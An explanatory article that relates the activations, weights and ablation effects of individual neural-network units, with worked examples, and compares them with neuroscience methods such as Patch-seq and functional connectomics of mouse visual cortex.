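# Linking the activations, weights and behaviour of individual units in neural networks

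## Three ways to describe one unit

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good, and nobody has to know what any single weight is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what the trained network computes and how.

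Much of this research breaks the network into units, where a unit is any single component whose activity is one number per input. The most familiar unit is the neuron, a built-in component that applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as slightly overlapping directions. Researchers therefore also study units they extract after training, such as learned features.

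A researcher can describe any unit at three levels: the inputs that activate it, the weights that connect it to the rest of the network, and what changes downstream when its activity changes. Neuroscientists need different equipment for each of the comparable descriptions of a brain cell. In an artificial network, all three come from the same file of weights, which makes such networks a good place to study how the levels are related and whether knowing one is enough to predict the others.

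### What a neuron computes

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the text. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, follow earlier work in calling this vector the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream by multiplying it by some weights, and writes to it by adding a vector. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, most closely examined a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, whose stream has 1,024 numbers and whose 24 layers each have 4,096 neurons.

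Each of those neurons computes

activation = f(w_in·x + b)

where x is the residual stream after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard scale. The vector w_in has the same length as x, and w_in·x is their dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The constant b is the bias, and f is the activation function. The simplest choice of f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. GPT-2 has GELU, a smooth curve close to ReLU.

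The neuron then adds the vector activation × w_out to the stream. After the last layer, the network normalises the stream once more. The unembedding matrix W_U holds one vector for every possible next token, and a token's score is the dot product of its vector with the normalised stream. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, w_in determines which inputs activate a neuron, and w_out determines its effects downstream. The entries of w_in are the neuron's reading weights, and those of w_out are its writing weights, which many papers call output weights.

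A unit's activation profile is how strongly it responds to each input in a dataset, so it shows when the unit is active. The unit's reading weights determine which directions in the input it detects, which helps explain why it is active on some inputs and silent on others. Its writing weights determine what it contributes when active. To find out whether that contribution makes any difference, an experimenter can change the unit's activity and measure what changes in later components or in the network's output. This change is the unit's effect. The unit's input-output behaviour is the whole relation between what it detects and the effect it has.

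### One neuron worked through

Suppose a network has a residual stream of only two numbers and no normalisation. One of its neurons has w_in = (1, 0), b = −0.5 and w_out = (0.6, 0.8), with ReLU as f. For the input x = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 1×2 + 0×1 − 0.5 = 1.5. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is also 1.5. The neuron then adds 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) to the stream, changing it from (2, 1) to (2.9, 2.2).

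Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" with unembedding vector (1, 1) and "dog" with (1, −1). Without the neuron, "cat" scores 2 + 1 = 3 and "dog" scores 2 − 1 = 1. The neuron adds 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1 to the first score and 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3 to the second, so they end at 5.1 and 0.7. With two tokens, softmax depends only on the gap between the scores. The gap grows from 2 to 4.4, so the probability of "cat" rises from about 88% to about 99%.

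A researcher could have found the direction of this change without running the network. Multiplying W_U by w_out gives the change in each score per unit of activation, which is 1.4 for "cat" and −0.2 for "dog". Gurnee and colleagues computed the same product for neurons in GPT-2 and found one that raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years when they appear in text.

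Running the example neuron on four inputs gives a small activation profile:

| Input x | w_in·x + b | Activation | Vector written | Change in "cat" score | Change in "dog" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.9, 1.2) | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| (1, −3) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| (0.3, 5) | −0.2 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | −1.5 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The neuron is active on half of the inputs, and its mean activation is 0.5. The reading weights account for this pattern. The second entry of w_in is zero, so the second number of the input has no effect, and because of the bias, the neuron is active only when the first number exceeds 0.5.

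Researchers measure the effect experimentally through ablation, in which they remove a unit's activity or fix it at a constant, then compare the outputs. Setting the activation to zero on the input (2, 1) removes (0.9, 1.2), and the scores fall back to 3 and 1. The same ablation changes nothing on (0.3, 5), because the neuron was already inactive. If the activation is instead fixed at its mean of 0.5, the neuron writes (0.3, 0.4) on every input, and the probability of "cat" on (2, 1) drops to about 94%, compared with 88% under ablation to zero. The size of the measured effect therefore depends on the value that replaces the activation. In steering, the experimenter artificially raises the activity instead. At an activation of 3, "cat" scores 7.2 and "dog" 0.4.

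Real neurons are harder to follow because, for most of them, components in later layers also use their output. Path ablation can isolate a single route by deleting a neuron's contribution from the input of one later component and leaving it in place for all the others. Gurnee and colleagues did this with a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 and an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in layer 5. The neuron's activity made the head attend more to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no content, and reduced the head's output.

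Even in the last layer, the product of W_U and w_out does not always show what a neuron does. The same team found a last-layer neuron with unusually large weights and almost no direct influence on the token scores. When they fixed its activation at high values, the residual stream grew longer, so the final normalisation step scaled everything down. This made the prediction less certain but hardly changed the ranking of the tokens. In some cases, though, a higher activation made the prediction more certain, so this account of the neuron is incomplete.

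### Gated neurons

Most recent language models have a different kind of neuron. Gated units go back to 2017, and in 2020 Noam Shazeer showed that several variants improve transformers. One of these, SwiGLU, is now standard in many open models, among them Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). A gated neuron has two reading vectors and multiplies their results:

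activation = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x)

Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. Its curve resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

Suppose the example neuron has a gate vector (0, 1), the same w_in = (1, 0), and no bias. On the input (2, 1), Swish(1) is about 0.73, so the activation is 0.73 × 2 ≈ 1.46 and the neuron writes roughly (0.88, 1.17). On (−2, 1), the gate has the same value but w_in·x is −2, so the activation is −1.46 and the neuron subtracts the same vector. On (2, −1), the gate is −0.27 and the activation is about −0.54. Gerstner and Schütze stress both of these negative cases because a ReLU neuron can only add its writing vector or write nothing. A profile that lists only the inputs with the largest positive activations would omit the inputs on which a gated neuron subtracts its writing vector.

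Engineers can also start with a desired behaviour and choose weights to produce it. *Kolpona* (2026) describes a system that improves a language model's hardware-design code by writing individual gated neurons by hand. Each "program" is a choice of three vectors. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models it edits, a neuron holds 7,680 weights, or 2,560 for each vector. These neurons have no bias, so their threshold has to come from a direction in which the input is nearly constant.

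### Why raw sizes cannot be compared

Doubling the earlier ReLU neuron's reading weights and bias, to (2, 0) and −1, and halving its writing weights, to (0.3, 0.4), leaves its output unchanged. On the input (2, 1), the weighted sum is now 4 − 1 = 3, the activation is 3, and the neuron writes 3 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.9, 1.2), as before. The same holds for every input because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive number c, so a factor c in the reading weights and bias cancels against a factor 1/c in the writing weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) contains the general proof for fully connected networks. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) sets out, each neuron has its own free factor, so a network with a million ReLU neurons has a million independent factors that can change its weights without changing its function.

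This rescaling symmetry makes units hard to compare. In the example, the mean activation doubles from 0.5 to 1, the norm (length) of the reading weights rises from 1 to 2, and that of the writing weights falls from 1 to 0.5. The sum of the squared norms, which Gurnee and colleagues recorded for every neuron in their study, rises from 2 to 4.25. Yet no experiment on the network's outputs could distinguish the two versions. Gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in a weight, don't solve this problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that for gated neurons, the gradients on the two rescaled weight vectors shift in opposite directions while the neuron's contribution stays the same. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the same problem undermined an earlier family of measures of how broad a trained network's solution is.

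Rescaling leaves some quantities unchanged. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that the directions of the weight vectors stay the same. So do the cosine of the angle between the reading and writing weights, the product of their norms, the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is active, the vector it writes on each input, and the correlation between two neurons' activation profiles.

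How exact the symmetry is depends on the activation function, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) classifies the cases for transformers. With GELU, rescaling changes the function. If the example neuron had GELU, the doubled version would write a vector about 7% longer on the input (2, 1), so raw sizes are a little less arbitrary in GPT-2, which uses GELU, than in a ReLU network. Training can further limit the freedom to rescale. Many networks are trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and the penalty on the doubled neuron is more than twice that on the original.

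Multiplying a gated neuron's w_in by a factor and dividing its w_out by the same factor leaves its behaviour exactly unchanged, provided w_gate stays fixed. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that w_gate cannot be rescaled in this way because multiplying Swish's input by a positive factor does not multiply its output by the same factor, as it would with ReLU. The factor applied to w_in can even be negative, because the activation is proportional to w_in·x. Gerstner and Schütze accordingly point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out preserves the neuron's behaviour. Whether a gated neuron counts as "positively" active on some input is therefore a convention, which a researcher has to fix before comparing signs across neurons.

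### Determined is not the same as predictable

A network's weights and input together determine every activation and the result of every ablation. As Chris Olah notes in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), interpretability researchers can therefore record every neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, silence any neuron, and study the same neuron as colleagues elsewhere. Neuroscientists cannot fully do any of these things. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues observe in *Visualizing Weights* (2021), even a complete connectome, the map of which neurons in a brain connect to which, would show only which weights are not zero. It would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

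Nothing in an artificial network is hidden in that sense. Voss and colleagues argue that the difficulty is working out what the visible numbers represent. There are too many to understand one by one. The 98,304 neurons of the GPT-2 model above produce nearly ten trillion activations on the 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues ran through it. People need short descriptions, such as "active on the names of Canadian places" or "raises the scores of years", or a single statistic, such as the fraction of inputs on which a neuron is active. It is an open question whether a short description at one level predicts a short description at another.

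There are good reasons to expect that it sometimes will not. A neuron's own weights determine how it responds to any input x, but earlier layers and the choice of text determine which inputs it receives. If the first number of x never rose above 0.5, the example neuron would never be active, even with the same weights. Its effect also depends on what comes after it. If w_out had raised the scores of "cat" and "dog" equally, softmax would have returned the same probabilities with or without the neuron.

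Shortening a description can also remove important information. To relate neurons two layers apart in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, Voss and colleagues multiply the weight matrices between them and ignore the nonlinear step in the middle. In one case, certain detectors of fine texture both excite and inhibit a neuron two layers later that detects the boundaries of objects, depending on which side of the boundary the texture lies. The two influences cancel in the product, which therefore suggests that the texture detectors do neither, although the full weights contain the information about both.

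Researchers therefore look for relations that hold over many units. A cross-level correlation is a statistical relation between summaries taken at two different levels, such as the norm of a neuron's writing weights and the damage done by ablating it. To recover such a correlation, a researcher computes both summaries for many units, estimates the relation on some of them, and tests whether it predicts the second summary from the first on units left out of the estimate. Units from another layer or network make a harder test than units picked at random from the same layer. Without this test, a researcher who tries enough pairs of summaries will find some that correlate by chance.

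A correlation can pass this check without reflecting anything the network computes. Suppose a layer has a hundred copies of the example neuron, each rescaled by its own factor c. Each copy's mean activation is 0.5 × c and the norm of its reading weights is c, so the two correlate perfectly across the layer, including on held-out copies. Yet all hundred neurons do the same thing, and the correlation comes only from the differences in c.

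Other correlations come partly from the formula. Lowering the example neuron's bias from −0.5 to −1.5 leaves it active on only one of the four inputs. Some link between low biases and rare activity is therefore expected in any network, and only the strength of that link is informative. A correlation of 0.5 across thousands of neurons is hard to attribute to chance, but it accounts for only a quarter of the variance in a linear fit, so a prediction for any one neuron may be far off.

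### Marr's levels of analysis

The word "level" has an older use in this area, from the vision scientist David Marr, who proposed that any information-processing system can be analysed at three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which brings methods from neuroscience to AI, explains these levels using a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does and why. The register adds prices because addition is the right way to combine them into a bill. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the form of the numbers, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers the parts that perform the procedure, which could be gears in one register and circuits in another.

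Activations, weights and effects all belong to just one of Marr's three levels, implementation. The 2024 paper places the study of what a neuron responds to at that level, along with ablation and the search for the part of a network that carries out a function. Gurnee and colleagues likewise class the question of whether neurons in different networks respond to the same inputs as one about implementation.

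Joining them would therefore leave Marr's other questions open. A full account of one gear in the cash register would cover what turns it, how its teeth mesh with the next gear and what happens when someone removes it, but a reader might still not know that the machine adds. The 2024 paper makes a similar point about brains, that the activity of individual neurons often isn't enough to explain a computation, and that neuroscientists consider it alongside behaviour, wiring and the joint activity of populations of cells.

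## Recording gene expression, shape and electrical activity from the same brain cell

Because each property of a brain cell requires its own equipment, neuroscientists have often had to measure different properties in different cells.

Researchers can now measure gene expression, shape and electrical behaviour in the same neuron. Gene expression is how actively the cell uses each of its genes, which researchers estimate by counting RNA molecules, the working copies the cell makes of its genes. Shape is the layout of the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals, and its axon, the branch that sends them. Electrical behaviour is how the neuron's voltage responds to current, including when it fires spikes, the brief voltage pulses neurons use to signal to one another.

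### Why separate datasets are not enough

Suppose one laboratory finds that half the neurons in a piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, use a certain gene. A second laboratory records other neurons from the same piece and finds that half of them fire quickly. The two datasets would look the same whether all the fast cells use the gene, none of them do, or the two properties are unrelated.

Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021) similarly write in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* that, before their project, laboratories had applied new single-cell methods in independent studies, without coordinating them to establish how one kind of property corresponds to another.

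Software can merge separate datasets by pairing each cell with the most similar cell in the other set, but it can only compare measurements that both sets contain. *Integrating single-cell transcriptomics with cellular phenotypes* (Camunas-Soler, 2023) cites a case where the two sets shared only two usable genes. Merging them this way assumes that cells with similar values for the shared genes are alike in other ways too, which is much of what the researcher wanted to find out.

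Earlier electrophysiologists tried to measure both electrical activity and gene expression in one cell by recording from a neuron and then sucking out its contents, but they had to choose a few dozen genes at most to test for. *Q&A* (Cadwell, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) describes one attempt to sequence all the RNA, which covered three neurons from brain slices and detected fewer than 2,000 genes in each. In 2016 two groups, one of them Cadwell's, published a better method, Patch-seq. Cadwell's version detected about 7,000 genes per cell.

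### Patch-seq step by step

The experimenter cuts a thin slice of living brain tissue, presses the tip of a glass pipette against one neuron and breaks through its membrane, so that the fluid in the pipette joins the inside of the cell. The experimenter then injects steps of current through the pipette and records the voltage. Positive steps move the voltage towards the cell's firing threshold, and negative steps move it away. Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, used 600-millisecond steps and computed 29 features from the voltage traces, such as spike width and the highest firing rate.

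These features describe how a cell turns current into spikes. They do not show which sights or movements make the cell fire in a living animal, so they resemble an artificial neuron's activation function more than its activation profile.

Most problems at this stage show up as a drifting resting voltage. *Scaled, high fidelity electrophysiological, morphological, and transcriptomic cell characterization* (Lee, Budzillo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Allen Institute for Brain Science refined Patch-seq on more than 8,000 neurons from mouse visual cortex. The institute's software checks that the voltage is stable before each stimulus and returns to within one millivolt of its target afterwards, and repeats the stimulus if either check fails. With the refined protocol, 97% of cells passed the electrical checks.

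During the recording, a dye called biocytin spreads from the pipette into the cell's branches. The experimenter later stains the slice, which turns the dye dark, and traces the branches under a microscope. The tracing shows the cell's shape but not which cells it connects to. Finding those connections requires other methods, such as electron-microscope wiring maps.

The experimenter extracts the RNA last, using gentle suction to draw the cell's nucleus to the pipette tip and then withdrawing the pipette slowly, over as much as eight minutes. The membrane stretches until it breaks, and ideally it reseals around both the nucleus and the cell left behind. One neuron contains only about ten trillionths of a gram of RNA, and common environmental enzymes can destroy all of it. Too much suction also pulls in material from outside the cell. Lee and colleagues found much better RNA in samples that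 included the nucleus. They judged each sample by comparing its most characteristic genes with those of cells sequenced by a standard method, and 93% of the samples passed.

Recovering the cell's shape fails most often, with a pass rate of 46%. Removing the nucleus can make the cell body collapse, so the dye leaks out. In other cells the dye barely reaches the axon, or the axon extends out of the slice. Lee and colleagues recommend monitoring the electrical resistance at the end of the extraction, which shows how well the membrane has resealed. Discarding cells below 100 megaohms would remove about 30% of the failures and less than 5% of the usable shapes. Overall, though, resistance predicted which cells would yield a usable shape only a little better than chance.

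Electrical behaviour and RNA data were both usable for 91% of cells, but only 39% also had usable data on shape. The cells with complete data may not be typical, since a neuron with a long axon is more likely to lose part of it at the edge of the slice.

The last step assigns each cell to a transcriptomic type, a group of neurons with similar gene expression. Researchers define these types beforehand from large reference datasets, which they make by separating the cells in a piece of tissue and sequencing thousands of them. Scala and colleagues correlated each Patch-seq cell's expression with the average expression of every type and chose the closest match. They repeated this with random resamples of the genes to check whether the match was stable, and combined the results from seven reference datasets. Because the assignment uses only gene expression, researchers can then use the data to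 test whether cells of the same type also share a shape or a firing pattern.

### Distinct families, blurred types

Scala and colleagues recorded from more than 2,000 neurons in the motor cortex of adult mice. They sequenced the 1,329 that passed the first quality checks and recovered shapes for 646 of those. After they removed cells that matched no type well, 1,227 remained, from 77 of the 90 known types.

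The types belong to larger families. Most cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning they make other neurons more likely to fire. The rest are inhibitory and fall mainly into the *Pvalb*, *Sst*, *Vip* and *Lamp5* families, each named after a characteristic gene. These families differed clearly in electrical behaviour. For example, *Pvalb* cells fire fast, while *Sst* cells rebound strongly after a negative current. Shape separated the inhibitory families less well than electrical behaviour did, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

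Within a family, however, cells varied gradually. In the *Vip* family, the membrane time constant (how slowly the voltage responds to current) declined from one type to the next with no clear boundary. *Pvalb* cells in one layer of the cortex ranged from small and bushy to wide or tall, with intermediate shapes. Excitatory cells whose axons stay within the cortex and nearby structures followed a single gradient, in which gene expression changed steadily with depth.

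The team measured this pattern by comparing pairs of types within the same family. Types with more similar gene expression also had more similar electrical behaviour, with a correlation of 0.60 over 200 pairs. Those pairs come from only 50 types, so they are not 200 independent observations, and averaging the cells of each type hides the variation within it. The result still supports a relation between gene expression and electrical behaviour within families, which a simple list of distinct types would not show.

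The boundaries between some cell types are blurred even in gene expression. When Lee and colleagues matched visual cortex cells to reference types, most cells with good-quality RNA fitted one type, but others fell between closely related types. Some of the reference cells did too, which suggests that poor Patch-seq samples are not the only cause.

### Predicting electrical behaviour from genes

A researcher with paired data can try to predict one kind from the other, but this is difficult because there are many genes and few cells. *Sparse bottleneck neural networks for exploratory non-linear visualization of Patch-seq data* (Bernaerts, Berens and Kobak, 2020) used 1,213 cells from the motor cortex dataset, with 1,000 genes and 16 electrical features for each. An ordinary linear regression would need 16,000 coefficients, one for each pair of gene and feature, and could easily fit chance patterns.

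Reduced-rank regression cuts this number by first combining the genes into a few scores, then predicting every feature from those scores. It chooses the matrices W and V that minimise

‖Y − XWVᵀ‖²

where X holds the gene expression, with one row per cell, and Y holds the electrical features. W turns genes into scores and V turns scores into features. With two scores, W and V have 2,032 entries between them.

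For example, a model with one score might have a weight of 0.5 for gene A and −0.5 for gene B. If a cell's expression of A is one standard deviation above average and its expression of B is one below, its score is (0.5 × 1) + (−0.5 × −1) = 1. If V assigns 0.8 to firing rate and −0.6 to spike width, the model predicts that the cell's firing rate is 0.8 standard deviations above average and its spike width is 0.6 below.

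The sparse version also selects genes by adding the penalty λ Σᵢ‖Wᵢ‖, where Wᵢ is the row of weights for gene i and λ sets the penalty's strength. Because the penalty applies to the length of a whole row, it tends to set all of a gene's weights to zero together, which drops the gene from the model. Scala and colleagues used this method with 25 genes and five scores. On cells left out of the fitting, their model's predictions accounted for 38% of the variance in 17 electrical features (R² = 0.38).

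A sparse bottleneck network replaces the linear steps with a small neural network. Its layers compress the genes into two numbers. One branch then reconstructs the gene expression from those two numbers, while another predicts the electrical features. After training with the same kind of penalty, Bernaerts and colleagues kept the 25 genes with the largest weights, deleted the others and trained the network further. They tested it against linear models on held-out cells from the motor cortex and from the Allen Institute's visual cortex dataset:

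| Model, each using 25 genes | R², motor cortex | R², visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 scores | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Linear, 16 scores | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bottleneck network, 2 numbers | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The network uses two numbers to express what takes the linear model many more scores, which makes the result easy to plot, but it hardly improves the best prediction. The visual cortex dataset contains only inhibitory neurons and has a different, longer list of features, so its lower values do not show that genes matter less in that region.

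The averages also hide large differences between features. In motor cortex, the network reached an R² of 0.72 for maximum firing rate and 0.71 for spike width, but less than 0.1 for some other features.

Some of the selected genes plausibly affect firing directly, but neither list can be read as a list of causes. *Kcnc2*, for instance, encodes a channel that lets potassium through the membrane, and the fast-firing *Pvalb* cells use this channel more than other cells do. Bernaerts and colleagues treat its role as a hypothesis for experiments to test. A gene can also predict firing only because it marks a family of cells that fire alike, as *Pvalb* does. When Scala and colleagues allowed only ion channel genes, R² fell only from 0.38 to 0.33, which means that many different sets of genes carry similar information. Retraining the bottleneck network can also slightly change which 25 genes it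 selects.

### Predicting the family from electrical behaviour

The Allen Institute's visual cortex study, which Nathan Gouwens and colleagues published in 2020, predicted in the other direction, from electrical features to gene-based families. It supplied over 4,000 of the neurons that Lee and colleagues later analysed. *Cross-Species Transfer Learning for Electrophysiology-to-Transcriptomics Mapping in Cortical GABAergic Interneurons* (Schwider and Ramezani, 2026) repeated the 2020 study's method on 3,699 inhibitory mouse neurons and found the same main separations. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, identified the correct one of five families for 91% of held-out cells. Always guessing the largest family would be right for 45%.

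The newer model is a recurrent neural network that takes in twelve groups of electrical features one after another and learns how much to weight each. Its best version reached 92%, a small gain over the older method.

This accuracy is compatible with the modest R² values for predicting electrical features from genes. Assigning a cell to one of five broad families requires only the differences between them, but predicting its exact spike width also requires the finer variation within each family.

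The same approach worked less well on 506 human neurons from surgically removed tissue. The random forest classified 75% of them correctly, and 58% of the neurons belonged to one family. Schwider and Ramezani then trained their network on mouse and human cells together before fine-tuning it on human cells. It reached 79.1% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a basic network trained only on human cells. However, a version with learned weighting and artificial extra examples of the rarer families reached 78.2% without any mouse data, so the evidence that mouse cells helped is weak.

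### Where shape and gene expression diverge

Shapes are harder to compare than firing rates because two branching cells have no obvious set of matching points. In *CAJAL enables analysis and integration of single-cell morphological data using metric geometry*, Govek, Nicodemus and colleagues (2023) place points along each cell's branches and measure the distance between every pair of points within the cell. An algorithm then looks for the pairing of points between two cells that best preserves those distances. The remaining mismatch measures how much one cell would have to deform to take the shape of the other.

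With this measure, a classifier predicted a neuron's gene-based class from its dendrites with 64% accuracy in one Patch-seq dataset and 52% in another, choosing from six or nine classes. Shape therefore predicts gene expression, but far from completely.

Govek and colleagues then used Scala and colleagues' motor cortex data to compare the distances between neurons in shape, gene expression and electrical behaviour. Extratelencephalic neurons, excitatory cells whose axons reach beyond the cortex and its neighbouring structures, varied widely in dendrite shape but not correspondingly in gene expression. In *Lamp5* and *Vip* cells, dendrite shape varied little compared with gene expression.

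Slicing may account for some of the variation in extratelencephalic cells, since Cadwell and colleagues warn that elaborate dendrites may not survive it. Timing may also contribute, because RNA in a cell lasts for hours, while an adult neuron built most of its branches long before the experiment, perhaps with genes it no longer uses much.

Even when gene expression and cell shape vary together, the genes may not directly affect the shape. The team found 173 genes associated with dendrite shape in inhibitory neurons, but the expression of 111 of them also differed between transcriptomic types. Most of the associations could therefore arise because types differ in both gene expression and shape.

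Scala and colleagues also found mismatches in electrical behaviour. One *Lamp5* type fires more like *Vip* and *Sst* cells than like the rest of its family, and extratelencephalic neurons overlap electrically with excitatory cells whose axons project less far. A researcher with only the gene expression data or only the recordings would have grouped these cells differently.

### Reading a neuron's location from its spikes

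Patch-seq mostly records cells in brain slices, so it usually doesn't capture their activity while an animal is seeing or behaving. *Neurons throughout the brain embed robust signatures of their anatomical location* instead used silicon-probe recordings from awake mice to test whether the timing of a neuron's spikes reveals where in the brain it sits. The main dataset had 18,691 neurons from 32 mice watching moving patterns and film clips.

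The team summarised each neuron with 14 standard statistics, such as its mean firing rate. A linear classifier given these statistics distinguished hippocampus, midbrain, thalamus and visual cortex with 53% accuracy, averaged over the four regions, where chance is 25%. A small neural network given the whole distribution of gaps between spikes reached 65%.

Neurons from the same mouse might share quirks specific to that animal, so the researchers also withheld entire mice from training. Accuracy on the new mice was still 65%, but networks trained on the neurons' responses to particular moving patterns lost accuracy on new animals, a difference that withholding only individual cells would not have revealed.

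When the team averaged the predictions for neurons recorded close together on a probe, accuracy rose to 89%. That figure requires a group of cells known to be neighbours, so it does not measure what can be inferred from one neuron's spikes. A classifier trained on these mice also identified the four regions with about 80% accuracy in recordings from another laboratory, whose mice turned a wheel to report what they saw.

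The classifier was much less accurate at finer distinctions. For six areas within the visual cortex, its accuracy on single neurons from new mice was 26%, against 17% by chance, and it did little better than chance on the other laboratory's data. The layers of the visual cortex were easier to tell apart than its areas, perhaps because the areas contain mostly the same kinds of cells.

Decoding a neuron's location from its spike timing shows only that the two are correlated, although the team describes location as part of the neural code. Brain regions differ in their cell types, ion channels and local circuits, and any of these differences could produce the pattern even if other neurons don't use it. The researchers propose testing this more directly by altering the location signature in a neuron's spikes, leaving its other signals as intact as possible, and checking whether perception or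 behaviour changes. They call the technical barriers daunting.

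## Relating a brain cell's wiring to its activity

Functional connectomics shows which other cells a neuron connects to, which Patch-seq and silicon probes do not. Researchers record neurons in a living animal, then slice up the same piece of brain, reconstruct its wiring from electron microscope images and match the recorded cells to the reconstructed ones. For each neuron, they get something like a unit's activation profile and its weights.

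In 1979 Francis Crick said it was no use asking for things like the wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain together with the firing of all its neurons. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset that comes close to this, from the MICrONS project, covering about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

### From a living mouse to a wiring diagram

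The mouse's excitatory neurons made a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron fires. The team imaged this glow in 14 sessions of about 84 minutes each, while the mouse, awake with its head held still, watched film clips, computer-rendered scenes and artificial patterns. They recorded an estimated 75,909 neurons across four visual areas. In every session, they showed six ten-second clips ten times each to measure how reliably each neuron responded to the same input.

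The team then cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched in shifts around the clock so they could stop the machine before it lost several sections in a row. Five automated electron microscopes took about six months to image the sections. Software traced the cells through the stack of images and found 524 million synapses, the contacts at which one neuron signals to another. When the team checked the software against synapses they had marked by hand, 96% of the synapses it detected were real, and it had found 89% of the real ones.

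Thin axons are the hardest to reconstruct. Proofreaders have to join fragments that the software left separate and split cells that it merged. One axon can need between 100 and 1,000 edits, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. The dataset contains more than 200,000 cells, but only 1,433 neurons had proofread axons when it was released.

The last step is to match the two sets of images. Experts marked nearly 3,000 landmarks visible in both, mainly cell bodies and the branching points of blood vessels, and used them to compute a transformation from one set to the other. The transformation misplaced the landmarks by 3.8 micrometres on average. Using it as a guide, experts matched 15,439 reconstructed neurons to recordings by hand. Some neurons were active in several sessions, and the experts matched each session independently. Recordings they assigned to the same neuron resembled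 each other more than recordings from adjacent neurons did, as they should if the matches were right.

Two automatic methods agreed with the matches made by people 83% and 84% of the time. When only the matches shared by both methods were kept, agreement rose to 89%. Each wrong match pairs one cell's activity with another cell's wiring. This error cannot arise in an artificial network, because each neuron's activations and weights share an index.

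### Do similar neurons connect more often?

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that groups of connected neurons keep each other active, an idea people often shorten to "neurons that fire together, wire together". Experiments on small pieces of visual cortex have since found that excitatory neurons with similar responses connect more often than others. Proximity might explain this, though, because nearby neurons often respond to similar things and have more chances to connect.

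Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the MICrONS data to separate the two explanations. They started from 148 neurons with proofread axons and compared each with three groups of other neurons:

- partners, which received at least one synapse from it
- near misses, whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of its axon but received no synapse
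- neurons in the same region whose dendrites never came that close.

Suppose an axon passes close to ten neurons and forms synapses with two of them. If only proximity mattered, those two should resemble the axon's own neuron no more than the other eight do.

The team measured resemblance by signal correlation, which compares two neurons' activation profiles by correlating their responses to the same videos. Because the recordings contained few repeated clips, the researchers trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses and showed this "digital twin" 250 new clips. In tests on other mice, the team used correlations from longer recordings as a benchmark. The twin's correlations were closer to this benchmark than those computed directly from as few repeated clips as MICrONS had. The main results also held when the team used the recorded responses instead of the twin's.

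Partners had higher signal correlations than near misses, and near misses had higher signal correlations than other neurons in the region. This was true within the primary visual cortex, within the higher visual areas, and for connections between them in both directions. An axon therefore tends to run near neurons that respond similarly to its own neuron, and it is more likely to connect to the more similar of the neurons it meets.

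The digital twin also describes each neuron by the place in the visual field it responds to and by 512 weights for the features it responds to there. Neurons that responded to nearby places tended to have axons and dendrites that ran alongside each other, but in general they did not form more synapses per millimetre of shared path. Neurons that responded to similar features tended to have more shared path and also to form more synapses per millimetre of it.

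Comparing connected pairs with the near misses changed the conclusion in at least one case. In the upper layers of primary visual cortex, connected neurons preferred lines of similar orientation, as earlier studies had found. But unconnected pairs were just as similar, probably because most neurons in that patch of cortex share a preference.

These effects are consistent but small. Within primary visual cortex, neurons formed on average only 1.12 synapses per millimetre of shared path, so most close encounters produce no synapse. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between signal correlation and synapse size, which indicates synaptic strength. This accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. The P value they give for 6,608 connected pairs would imply a correlation nearer 0.12, so the two numbers may come from different calculations. Even a correlation of 0.12 would account for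 less than 2% of the variance. Two neurons' activation profiles are therefore a poor guide to the strength of the connection between them.

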